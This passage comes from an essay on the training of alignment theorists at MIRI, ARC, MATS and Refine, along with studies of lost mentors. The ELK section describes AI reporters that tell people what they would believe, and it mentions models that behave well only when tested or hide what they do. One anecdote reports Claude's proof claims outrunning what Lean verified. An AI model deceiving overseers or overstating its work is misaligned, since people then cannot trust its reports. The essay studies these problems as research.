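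Critics most often object that the work has little contact with real AI systems. MIRI replies that agent foundations was meant to remove confusion ("deconfuse"), not to tell anyone how to build a system. Soares gave the example of infinity. Even the best mathematicians of 1700 reasoned badly about it, but an ordinary student can now reason well using Cantor's concepts. Yudkowsky compared alignment to trying to land on the Moon before anyone had invented calculus. *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* adds that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study, so it is hard to see what an experiment would test.

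Wittgenstein also wanted to remove confusion, and his followers had the same difficulty showing outsiders that they had succeeded. Logical induction is a good answer for one problem, because anyone can read the definition and check the proofs, but a researcher's report of feeling less confused is harder to judge. The reply also fits the 2017 programme badly, since Soares described its aim in 2020 as finding practical new foundations for AI that people could align.

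### After the institute

Most alignment researchers had turned to other approaches long before 2024. *What just happened?*, a 2026 essay by a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, traces the change to around 2016. Christiano and others argued that advanced AI might come from existing methods, so researchers should learn to align those. Many of them joined AI companies and worked on training language models with human feedback, which also made the models more useful and easier to sell. The essay calls this approach "pragmatic alignment" and argues that it left little difference between making AI safer and making it more capable.

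The essay also describes much deference, but to the heads of AI companies instead of Yudkowsky. Its author admits to once downvoting a post that criticised the field's closeness to those companies, for fear of alienating OpenAI. The essay is a participant's account and argues a case, but it shows that leaving Yudkowsky's school did not make people independent. The author now favours using agent foundations to align neural networks, a use that both MIRI and Christiano had tended to overlook.

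The field is still small. Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues planned for about 35 people at a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the third of its kind (*Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, 2025). Demski said in 2024 that he would keep studying when agents can trust their successors, this time in public. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), a study of AI systems that improve themselves, cites the school's earlier work on trust between agents and their successors.

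Other researchers have also taken up the school's ideas. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) applies the FairBot argument to groups of AI agents, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a theory of agents that must predict themselves as well as their surroundings. But *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that researchers have seriously neglected the most direct way to adapt AIXI, a standard model of an ideal agent, to an agent that is part of its environment.

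Levine's invitation presents FairBot and logical induction to mathematicians as active research topics. It reports that other researchers have checked this kind of cooperation using the proof assistant Lean. One of its open problems is how long a proof two FairBots with limited time must be able to search for before they cooperate.

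## Christiano and the Alignment Research Center

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the FairBot paper with five others, later led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped invent the method of training language models with human feedback. In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley to work on theory. ARC also housed a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, which became the independent organisation METR in 2023. ARC published one problem with rules for working on it and offered money for good attempts, whereas MIRI had looked for people who already shared its taste in problems.

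### Looking for the story that fails

Christiano described how he works in *My research methodology*. He thinks of a way to train an AI, then tries to tell a plausible story in which the training produces a system that deceives people and resists correction. If the story's details contradict each other, he looks for a different story. If he becomes convinced the story could happen, he changes the training method and starts again. The story doesn't have to be likely, because Christiano wanted a method that would work whatever neural networks tend to learn. Most proposals depend on those tendencies.

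Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, applied this to an invented case. An AI guards a diamond in a vault. The AI includes a predictor, which takes a plan of action and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the predicted video and choose a plan that seems to keep the diamond safe. But under some plans a thief takes the diamond and sticks a photograph of it in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to predict the theft and the photograph, so that information is somewhere inside it, even though the people watching see only a diamond.

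An obvious proposal is to train a second program, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on cases where they know the answer. But at least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in training. A "direct translator" finds the relevant fact in the predictor and reports it. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would say.

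| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and the camera works | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond and the camera works | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and the camera shows a photograph | No | Yes |

If people can label only the cases in the first two rows, training does not favour the direct translator. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* illustrates this with the example of a language model that always gives the answer a human is most likely to believe, and so says yes when asked whether it is being completely honest.

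One possible fix is to give people more information by adding cameras and staging some thefts in which a photograph fools a camera. A reporter that simulates a naive viewer would then fail in training. But the reporter could simulate a well-informed viewer instead, and a capable enough AI might find a trick that fools every camera and that nobody thought to stage.

Another repair is to favour simple reporters, on the grounds that simulating a person is complicated and looking up a fact should be easy. This fails if the predictor represents the vault in concepts very unlike ours, because translating them into a statement about a diamond might take a longer program than simulating a person. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* reports that ARC had found a counterexample to every training strategy it had thought of.

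### The contest of 2022

A newcomer could work on this problem without a supervisor, because the report set out the known counterexamples and a reader could test ideas against them. The problem also required much less logic than MIRI's problems. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, described it as a game, and he submitted entries.

The contest ran in January and February 2022. The Alignment Research Center first judged 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000. Karnofsky would have won $15,000 as well, but he was ineligible as a board member. The center reported receiving 197 proposals in all. It gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

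Nobody solved the problem. The contest seems to have been more useful for teaching the method and finding people who were good at it. Jacob Hilton, for example, won one early prize alone and shared another, and later led ARC's research.

The contest also showed how much newcomers still depended on ARC. In a comment on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one entrant posted some rough ideas that ARC thought the existing counterexamples covered, and asked ARC to explain why. Unlike R. L. Moore's students, the entrant had no axioms to check an answer against, and ARC's opinion decided whether a story was plausible.

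### Estimates without samples

ARC next looked for a way to tell whether a prediction looks good for the usual reason. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the vault example again. On an ordinary day, the camera shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If one could explain why the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera on ordinary days, one could check whether the same explanation covers a new plan. It would not cover a plan that puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera.

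That requires a definition of "explanation". Proof is too strict, since people can prove very little about a large neural network. In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed studying heuristic arguments, which give a reasoned estimate that further reasoning can revise. Number theorists have long used such arguments, for example to estimate how often n and n + 2 are both prime. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime, so if the two were independent, both would be prime about one time in (ln n)². But when n is odd, n + 2 is odd too, which doubles the estimate. When 3 does not divide n, it is more likely than usual to divide n + 2, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. Doing the same for every larger prime brings the total correction to about 1.32. The result fits actual counts of such pairs closely, so mathematicians trusted it without a proof.

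The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher's overview from June 2026, gives an example. Suppose someone wants to know what share of the numbers below 2³⁰ (roughly a billion) have an even number of prime factors, and finds that 60 out of 100 chosen at random do. A sampler would estimate 60%. A mechanistic estimator starts from an argument that the share should be about half and corrects only for the 100 numbers it has checked, so its estimate stays almost exactly 50%, which is much closer to the truth. The same caution could be useful with an AI that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

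### A result about random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to simple neural networks with random weights. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds up the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. The task is to estimate a network's average output over random inputs.

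If a neuron's total follows the standard bell curve, calculus gives its average output exactly, as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average from 100 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.06. In a wide network, the totals in the next layer are sums of many such outputs, so they also roughly follow bell curves, and the same calculation can be repeated. Wu and colleagues also use numbers called cumulants to track how neurons vary together and how far the totals depart from bell curves. Tracking higher orders of cumulant improves the estimate in wide networks but takes more computation.

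Wu and colleagues tested networks with 256 neurons in each layer. For the same amount of computation, the best versions of their method had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller in networks with four. With eight layers, the versions that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. The researchers also proved that for a fixed depth and high enough accuracy, the method's advantage grows in proportion to the width, though the proof covers only networks that use polynomials in place of the step that removes negative totals.

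The results for rare events matter most for alignment, since an AI might do something catastrophic only in very unusual situations. With enough computation for 5,695 samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,695. The new method's error stayed below 30% for events 100 times rarer.

These results are strong, but they apply to random networks, which have not learned anything, and ARC wants to explain trained ones. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to copy another, the method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect this is because their guarantees hold only for random networks. In comments on his *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining AlgZoo, its own collection of tiny trained networks, would be "a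 huge milestone".

### A second contest

In May 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd invited anyone to improve on these methods. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that the methods break down as networks get deeper. The rules allowed sampling, but ARC strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would not use it.

The first main round used networks with 32 layers, four times as many as the warm-up. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) put the total prize money above $150,000. The best entries tended to be variations on sampling. For the second round, which closed on 17 October, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), they wanted to make methods like ARC's more competitive. The change was a sensible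 way to encourage improvements to those methods, but it also made the second round a less demanding test of ARC's expectation.

The leaderboard was still a better outside check than the one in the 2022 contest, because a program calculated the scores and ARC could not dispute them. ARC judged some prizes itself. AIcrowd's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* says that these go to whatever most improves ARC's understanding, and that ARC is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling.

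### Leadership without Christiano, and with him again

In 2024 Christiano left to become head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and Hilton led the research in his absence. ARC kept its long-term aim, but its daily problems changed a good deal. Since early 2025 it has organised much of its work around a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. According to this conjecture, for any type of network and any level of precision, some mechanistic method does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. This gave researchers many separate problems with measurable answers, and they could hand some of these problems to academics in other fields. One researcher, quoted on ARC's blog, found progress in 2025 faster than at any time since joining as an intern in 2022.

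ARC did well without its founder in charge, which MIRI's theorists had little chance to do. But it still drew partly on his ideas. The method of tracking cumulants first appeared in an appendix to the 2022 paper, and Christiano was a joint senior author on the 2026 paper.

ARC also continued to work by proposing ideas and refuting them. For example, many cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no feasible analysis reveals more than its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a neural network this way, inspecting its finished weights would not reveal how it works. ARC's fix is to record each new structure as it forms during training.

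Meanwhile, work on the original problem slowed. The June 2026 overview describes mechanistic anomaly detection as "mostly on the back burner". Its author could not say how the method would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could. Christiano still hopes to define the diamond as whatever causes certain regularities in what people observe, but he calls this "far from a complete story".

Christiano returned as executive director in 2026, and Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. That September Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*), and he still advises the government one day a week. With these commitments, he will probably need Hilton to keep running much of the research.

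### Objections and replies

Many engineers would consider ARC's worst-case standard too strict, because a group that rejects a training method over one strange story may throw away something useful in practice. ARC grants that its counterexamples may never come up, but Christiano argues that a method that fails in a simple imagined case will probably fail in messier real ones too. This is a good reason to look for such cases, but a weaker reason to reject every method that has one. The matching sampling principle relaxes the standard for now, since it requires only good average performance on random networks. The worst case will matter again when ARC turns to trained networks, because training could produce a network that hides what it is doing.

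Outsiders also find the agenda hard to judge. ARC has no precise definition of "mechanistic", and it acknowledges in its June 2026 overview that it does not fully understand any non-trivial example of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. The explanations ARC hopes for would probably be too large for anyone to read. Asked about a chess program, Christiano said that an explanation should predict how often the program wins, with less computation than playing the games, but would not teach a person chess. Anyone could still test such an explanation by comparing its prediction with real games.

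ARC has been fairly open to criticism. Its blog recommended a series of posts by a former researcher, David Matolcsi, on obstacles to its plans. A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* discusses one difficulty, which is that language models learn facts nobody could deduce from a network's structure alone, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". An explanation therefore has to take some facts about the world as given. The June overview replies that sampling the world is safe because nature has not been trained to fool anyone, while a network might have been. This seems right in principle, but ARC has spent very little time on the details.

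Christiano gives ARC only about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. He is confident that every behaviour of a network has an explanation, but thinks explanations are more likely than not to be much harder to find than the behaviours themselves. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. MIRI never gave outsiders such definite estimates for its private programme.

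ARC may not have much longer than that. In November 2026, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). ARC is trying to speed up by automating its research, and has advertised for someone to lead that work. AI can already do a growing share of the technical work, but Christiano warns that AI's conceptual research may remain "slop" even when the need for new ideas is greatest.

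## Wentworth, Kosoy and the mentoring programmes

John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy each developed a mathematical agenda for alignment outside any university. Both have found students through MATS, a fellowship that began in late 2021. MATS provides funding, housing, offices and research management, so a theorist can take on a small group and get help with research without running an institute. The main programme lasts ten to twelve weeks, whereas Grothendieck's students had years to write a thesis.

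MATS originally stood for ML Alignment Theory Scholars. For winter 2022, the programme, then called SERI MATS, listed 17 mentors, including Wentworth, Kosoy and Nate Soares of MIRI, and each mentor set their own selection questions. According to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, the letters now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. Theory is one of seven tracks, and since summer 2026 MATS has reviewed applications centrally before mentors choose.

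### Many molecules, one temperature

A litre of air contains about 25,000 billion billion molecules, but their average energy, which determines the temperature, is almost all one needs to know to predict how the air will affect a thermometer. Wentworth calls a summary like this a natural abstraction. He conjectures that many everyday concepts, such as "tree", are also natural abstractions, and that very different minds will arrive at the same ones because these concepts depend mainly on how the world is organised. If he is right, an AI's concepts should largely match ours, which would remove one obstacle in ARC's diamond-in-the-vault problem.

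Wentworth later made the idea more precise with natural latents. In a box of gas that has settled to one temperature, for example, the temperature is a natural latent over the left and right halves because it meets two conditions. Someone who knows the temperature can learn nothing more about the molecules on the right from those on the left (mediation), and they could work out the temperature from either half alone (redundancy).

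Each condition is easy to meet without the other. A full list of the molecules on the left satisfies mediation, but nobody could reconstruct it from the right half. The number 7 satisfies redundancy, since anyone can write it down without looking at either half, but it does not explain why a hot left half goes with a hot right half.

Together, the conditions give a simple argument for shared concepts. Suppose Anna's summary satisfies mediation and Ben's satisfies redundancy. Once Anna's summary is known, the two halves carry no information about each other. But each half determines Ben's summary, so if his summary could still vary, one half would carry information about the other. Anna's summary must therefore determine Ben's. If both summaries are natural latents, each determines the other, so they contain the same information even if Anna and Ben give it different names.

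The argument assumes that Anna and Ben are looking at the same data and assign the same probabilities. It also doesn't show that "tree" is a natural latent, or that a neural network would use one.

### When the truth is not on the list

Kosoy, who worked in software engineering for more than 15 years, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that infra-Bayesianism is meant to deal with non-realizability, where the true world is not among a learner's hypotheses. Standard learning theorems often assume that it is. But an agent is part of its world, so it cannot hold a complete model of that world in its memory.

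For example, a learner might think that a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and consider the two equally likely, when the coin actually alternates, starting with heads. After the first heads, the learner is 90% sure of the first hypothesis and gives the next flip an 82% chance of heads. It lands tails, so the learner again considers the two hypotheses equally likely, and the cycle repeats forever. If the learner can bet a dollar on each flip at even odds, it will bet on heads and lose at every even-numbered flip, however much data it sees.

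Kosoy and her co-author Alex Appel let a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, the hypothesis "Every even-numbered flip is tails" includes every distribution where that is true and leaves the odd-numbered flips open. The agent chooses the policy with the best expected result in the worst case the set allows. Here it skips the odd-numbered flips, where it might lose every time, and wins a dollar on each even-numbered one. It misses the money it could have won on the odd-numbered flips, but it needs only one of its partial descriptions of the coin to be true, rather than a complete description.

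Kosoy and Appel's full theory uses infradistributions, which nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* describes as a generalisation of such sets. Kosoy also wants to apply the theory to several agents that learn about one another. Ordinary learning theory has trouble with this because each agent's hypotheses would have to include the other agents and their hypotheses about it.

### Two ways to train a student

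In late 2022 Wentworth ran six weeks of online workshops for his scholars, four a week. A participant named Rohan described each one in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*. In one exercise, a scholar listed proposals for aligning AI while the others tried to break them, much as ARC does. In another, scholars predicted where a ball rolling off a toy ramp would land and tried to get it into a cup in as few tries as possible. In the theory week, small groups had about ten minutes to invent a mathematical definition of an agent's "boundary" and then looked for mistakes in one another's definitions.

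The scholars were also supposed to state a conjecture about such a concept and prove it. Wentworth said this was the only workshop he had really got wrong. Many scholars had turned an intuitive idea into a definition but never claimed that anything followed from it. In the last week, Wentworth gave feedback on everyone's plans. Rohan got the most from Wentworth's incidental remarks, but thought people could get the same from reading his posts.

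Kosoy looked for people who were already mathematicians. MATS's page *Agent foundations* asked her applicants for experience of proving difficult original theorems and set them mathematical problems. Scholars had a weekly one-hour group call and received detailed comments on their drafts. The page also referred them to David Matolcsi's "mostly critical review" of infra-Bayesianism, published in February 2023, whereas few of the teachers in earlier sections sent newcomers to their critics.

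In February 2025, Kosoy's *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* proposed a three-month programme for two to four people. They would choose a project from her list, typically to explain one of the agenda's existing ideas more rigorously and perhaps prove some basic results about it. This resembles how Grothendieck handed out parts of his plan, whereas Wentworth mostly taught general research skills. Kosoy called the agenda "our last best chance" of solving the technical problem. Interest was modest, and she cancelled the programme for lack of funding.

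### Where the students went

Kosoy's students have published mainly on forums. LessWrong's list of posts on infra-Bayesianism includes a scholar's 2023 post on quantum logic. One scholar from her winter 2022 group went on to a long-term position working on the agenda.

Thomas Larsen was teaching himself infra-Bayesianism because he liked mathematics, and then joined Wentworth's group in the summer of 2022. MATS quotes him as saying that the programme gave him a much deeper view of the alignment problem. He worked at MIRI, left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation, and now works at the AI Futures Project. So his training may have succeeded by his own standards even though he left theory.

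MATS had trained more than 527 researchers by autumn 2026, and reports that they have produced over 200 papers and that 80% of alumni work in alignment, transparency or security. None of these figures separates theorists from everyone else. The 80% figure is also uncertain. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports a 2024 survey of the first four programmes in which 78% of respondents were doing alignment work, but only 72 people, or 46% of alumni, replied. Depending on what the non-respondents were doing, the true share could have been anywhere from about 36% to 90%. A 2025 survey had 123 respondents, and *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to answer.

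The evidence that some students branched out is better. MATS reports that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety organisations. Jesse Hoogland, for example, studied deceptive AI under Evan Hubinger, became interested in how AI systems develop during training, and now directs Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn, to alignment. But he was not a student of Wentworth or Kosoy, and neither of their groups has an equally clear example.

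### Refine

In 2022 the AI company Conjecture tried to produce independent theorists through Refine, an incubator run by Adam Shimi. Shimi wanted more people like Wentworth, Christiano and Kosoy, with radically different agendas of their own. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, he argued that newcomers who worked alone could get hardly any feedback, and that much good conceptual work needed only basic mathematics and philosophy. Refine's participants got feedback on their ideas but had no individual mentors to follow.

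Shimi scored the result 0 out of 5 in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. Two of the five participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still working out a direction, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one needed to learn more before working directly on alignment. All five said they would highly recommend the programme, and together they had published about 25 posts.

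Shimi blamed the recruitment first. He had advertised on websites and chat groups that alignment researchers already used, so the applicants were alike in many ways, and he had no real chance of attracting a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have put more weight on choosing people who could generate their own ideas and tolerate working alone, and started with exercises on the alignment problem itself. Conjecture did not run a second group. Shimi had come to think that creating new researchers left the hard questions to somebody else, and he wanted to work on them himself.

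Refine's score of 0 out of 5 is weak evidence that such training can't work, because very few researchers in any field start a new research direction, and the programme judged its participants within weeks of their finishing it. Suslin and Aleksandrov succeeded very young, but on problems that Luzin had chosen.

### Who supports theory in 2026

The theory streams MATS describes for autumn 2026 include ones on the mathematics of deep learning, systems of many agents, AI welfare and proofs that an AI's output is correct. ARC hosts fellows in its own offices. Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI, offers a stream on when one reasoner should trust another. According to his page, an applicant's fit is roughly their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill. None of the streams described is about natural abstractions or infra-Bayesianism.

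Kosoy and Appel work together as the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. In an undated grant application, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy reported spending about $400,000 in the previous year, from five sources that included MIRI and the British government's research agency ARIA. She asked for enough money to hire a third researcher, but the application raised nothing.

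Resolution is planned on a much larger scale. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus founded it in 2026 to combine theory, experiments and automated research, and they hope to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution plans to give a small part of it to others.

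Smaller groups still concentrate on people. Dovetail runs a fellowship in purely mathematical agent foundations, and researchers in that field met at Carnegie Mellon in March. AFFINE, a month-long seminar in 2026, had thirty participants, and its mentors included Kosoy and Demski. Its organisers thought that there were too few good mentors and that having one did not encourage people to find their own direction. They used an app where participants could offer to explain topics to one another, and told everyone not to aim for results within the month. Participants were very enthusiastic, but a survey taken a month later was too early to show whether any of them will find a new approach.

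### Proofs by machine

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell once thought they had proved a useful theorem relating two versions of redundancy for natural latents. In the deterministic version, each half of the gas determines the summary. In the weaker, stochastic version, one half may give only an estimate of the summary, but seeing the other half as well would not improve that estimate. The theorem stated that whenever a summary approximately satisfies the stochastic conditions, there is a deterministic summary with errors at most nine times as large. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake in the proof.

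In 2026 Lorell spent about a month getting AI models to write a new proof that the program Lean could check. Lorell's *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* announced that they had succeeded, but with 1,771 in place of nine. Readers then used AI to reduce the number to 698, 517, 96 and finally below 7, and one reader showed that it must be more than 2.

One reader wanted a stronger theorem that would limit the errors in mediation and redundancy separately instead of limiting their sum. Another reader's AI found a counterexample in which X is a fair coin toss and Y is a copy of X that is sometimes wrong. A stochastic summary can reveal X at random half the time and otherwise reveal nothing. It then explains half of the connection between X and Y, with half the redundancy error of a summary that always reveals X. A deterministic summary must either explain nothing or have at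 least the full redundancy error. The example doesn't contradict the original theorem, because the stochastic summary's total error is the average of the totals for revealing nothing and always revealing X, so it cannot be lower than both.

Lean is a very strong outside check on whether a proof is correct, and no teacher can overrule it. People still have to check that the proved statement is the one they meant. In this case, one reader had already written out the statement without AI and showed that the new proof covered that version too. But Lorell had not gone through the proof carefully and had no idea why the problem was so hard. Another participant enjoyed the challenge but doubted that the theorem was especially important to Wentworth's agenda.

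Demski's *What comes with cheap math?* describes a similar experience during two months of work with Anson Berns on trust between MIRI's logical inductors. They exchanged transcripts of their conversations with AI and had Claude check its proofs in Lean. Several times they found large gaps between what Claude claimed and what Lean had verified. Demski could not say whether this was faster than working the old way, and he then spent weeks trying to understand the results himself. He thinks the bottleneck is now human judgment about whether the mathematics describes anything real.

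Students have begun to work this way too. A MATS fellow under Richard Ngo reported in *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026) that AI had helped substantially with the mathematics. The projects Kosoy offered in 2025 involved making an existing idea rigorous and proving some basic results, which is close to what AI now does well. Students can therefore get further in ten weeks, but they may miss practice that used to teach them which definitions work. R. L. Moore's students would have learned much less if AI had proved his theorems for them.

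Resolution agrees that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that people currently learn to do it through long experience and intensive mentorship. But it does not plan to hire researchers who still need much mentoring. Its founders acknowledge that this could reduce opportunities for newcomers and have asked for ideas on creating more.

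## Studies of what happens when a leading researcher is lost

Raymond Wilder became a topologist in R. L. Moore's classes, but nobody knows what he would have done under another teacher. Strong students seek out strong teachers, who can often choose whom to accept. Moore's Theorem 15 trained students to do research but also removed those who couldn't, so the success of the rest does not show how much was due to training and how much to selection. The same problem arises with every school that has a demanding entrance, from Twardowski's seminar to MIRI. The best way to separate the two effects is to look at cases where a leading researcher was lost for reasons that had nothing to do with the students.

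### Training or selection

A large sample does not by itself show what causes a correlation. *The role of mentorship in protege performance* (2010) used the Mathematics Genealogy Project's records of 114,666 mathematicians and found that those who trained more students also tended to do better on other measures of academic success. That could be because good mathematicians attract more students. Waldinger's *Quality Matters* (2010) compared mathematics students who took doctorates in Germany between 1923 and 1938. Of those from the ten best departments, 25% later became full professors, compared with 12% of those from other departments. The best departments may have taught better, or they may have attracted the best students, since moving was easy and the average student changed university about once.

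Angrist and Diederichs (2025), in *Dissertation Paths*, tried to separate the two explanations using data on about 8,000 economics graduates of eight leading American universities. At first sight, advisers matter a good deal. For each additional paper that an adviser's earlier students had published on average, a current student published 0.43 more papers in the six years after the doctorate.

Angrist and Diederichs then compared whole year groups. An adviser who makes students better should raise a new department's average student output, while one who simply attracts its best students should leave the average unchanged. The study followed 385 advisers who had exceptionally successful students and changed institutions, and found little sign that average student output rose where these advisers arrived. Only the advisers' own recent publications still clearly predicted how much students published.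 The estimates are imprecise, and one person can change the average of a large year group only slightly, so good advising could still have a modest effect.

The adviser's age may matter too. *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (2026) found that students of early-career advisers published more and received more citations, even after allowing for the advisers' own publication records. Students of older advisers produced more disruptive research, but only if they already showed strong potential for it. These associations may not be causal, since ambitious students may prefer young advisers.

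### Germany after 1933

On 7 April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law to expel Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included most professors. By the end of 1934, German mathematics departments had lost 41 of their 224 professors, counting everyone with the right to lecture. The 41 were younger than their colleagues and much more productive. Their papers accounted for 47% of the whole group's citations.

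The losses were very uneven. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 professors, including Richard Courant, Paul Bernays and Emmy Noether. Berlin lost 5 of 13, while Hamburg and Munich lost nobody. When the education minister, Bernhard Rust, asked David Hilbert in 1934 how mathematics in Göttingen was now that it was free of Jewish influence, Hilbert answered that there was really no mathematics there any more.

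The dismissals suit Waldinger's study because the government chose which professors to dismiss by ancestry and politics, not by how their students were doing. Many posts then stayed empty for years because the German states did not want to pay a dismissed professor's pension and a successor's salary at the same time. Most of the dismissed professors soon emigrated, so they could hardly go on supervising in private.

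Waldinger measured a professor's quality by counting the citations to articles the professor had published in leading journals between 1925 and 1932, then dividing by eight, the number of years. Someone with two articles, cited 10 and 6 times, scored 2. A department's quality was the average score of the professors it had that year. He then compared how students' results changed after 1933 in departments that lost professors and in departments that did not. If the share of students who published well fell by 20 percentage points in the first group and by 5 in the second, he would attribute 15 points to the dismissals. This comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between departments and of Nazi policies that affected all departments alike. A few departments lost professors of below-average quality, so their average rose even as they shrank. That helped Waldinger distinguish the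 effect of having worse teachers from the effect of having fewer.

He had records for all 690 people who took doctorates in mathematics at German universities from 1923 to 1938, and could follow their careers into the 1980s. The effects of raising a department's quality by one standard deviation, a fairly typical gap between departments, were large:

| Later result | Share of all students | Effect of better faculty |
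|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Received any citations in their lifetime | 30% | +16 percentage points |

According to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), the students whose careers suffered most had highly cited supervisors. Waldinger repeated the analysis without Jewish students, whose own careers the Nazis had disrupted, and the results held.

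This is strong evidence that good mathematicians improve their students' prospects, and that Göttingen's success did not come only from attracting strong students, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of a dominant teacher. Göttingen's students lost most of a faculty, with its courses, seminars and contacts, and students in a department with ten good professors and no dominant one would have suffered in the same way. The figures for later careers also reflect patronage as well as training, because a supervisor in exile was in a poor position to recommend anybody for a German chair. And students who had not yet started a thesis had good reason to avoid a department that had just lost its best people, so part of the measured effect may still come from differences in which students enrolled.

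Waldinger's results conflict less than they seem to with those for American economists. He measured teachers by their research, which was also the only characteristic of advisers that still mattered when Angrist and Diederichs compared whole year groups. Neither result supports judging a teacher by a list of famous pupils.

### Colleagues, co-authors and rivals

Established researchers seem to have depended much less on colleagues in their department. In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger (2012) studied the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts in Germany. Losing colleagues in the same department did not reduce their output, even when those colleagues were very distinguished. An earlier draft of the paper (Waldinger 2009) also looked at co-authors and found a strong effect. The result for departments may not hold everywhere, since Bosquet, Combes and colleagues, in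 *Peer Effects in Academic Research*, found that colleagues affect one another in France, where a national contest determined which university researchers went to.

The difference between students and colleagues makes sense, because a professor already has problems to work on and can discuss them by letter, while a doctoral student needs someone nearby to suggest a problem and notice when the work is going wrong.

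*Which Peers Matter?*, by Borjas and Doran, uses the end of the Soviet Union to study the loss of peers within mathematics alone. It identifies 12,224 active Soviet mathematicians, of whom 1,051 emigrated. Jewish mathematicians had stronger reasons to leave because of a long history of discrimination, and nobody had foreseen that they would be able to. Borjas and Doran therefore used the share of Jewish mathematicians among a person's colleagues, co-authors and fellow specialists to predict how many from each group that person would lose.

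Mathematicians who stayed behind published about 7% more papers a year for every 10% of the specialists in their subject who emigrated. Losing department colleagues or an average co-author made no consistent difference, but among the 5% of mathematicians with the best co-authors, output fell by 8% for every 10% of their co-authors who emigrated.

Borjas and Doran attribute the gain to there being fewer people left to compete for posts and other resources. This also fits their earlier finding that in America, the output of mathematicians whose research was most like the Soviets' fell sharply after the émigrés arrived. But paper counts can mislead here. Someone who gets a post or a place in a journal because a better rival has left will publish more, but mathematics as a whole may be no better off.

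### Early deaths in the life sciences

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this claim by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Their median age was 61, and about 41% died suddenly.

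Azoulay and his co-authors first had to define the field that each scientist who died had left behind. They took the papers the scientist had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. For each paper, a program compared keywords, titles and abstracts to find the most similar papers by any author. They counted each of these sets as a subfield. The 3,076 subfields had an average of about 76 papers each at the time of the scientist's death. The researchers then matched them with subfields around similar papers by eminent scientists who were still alive.

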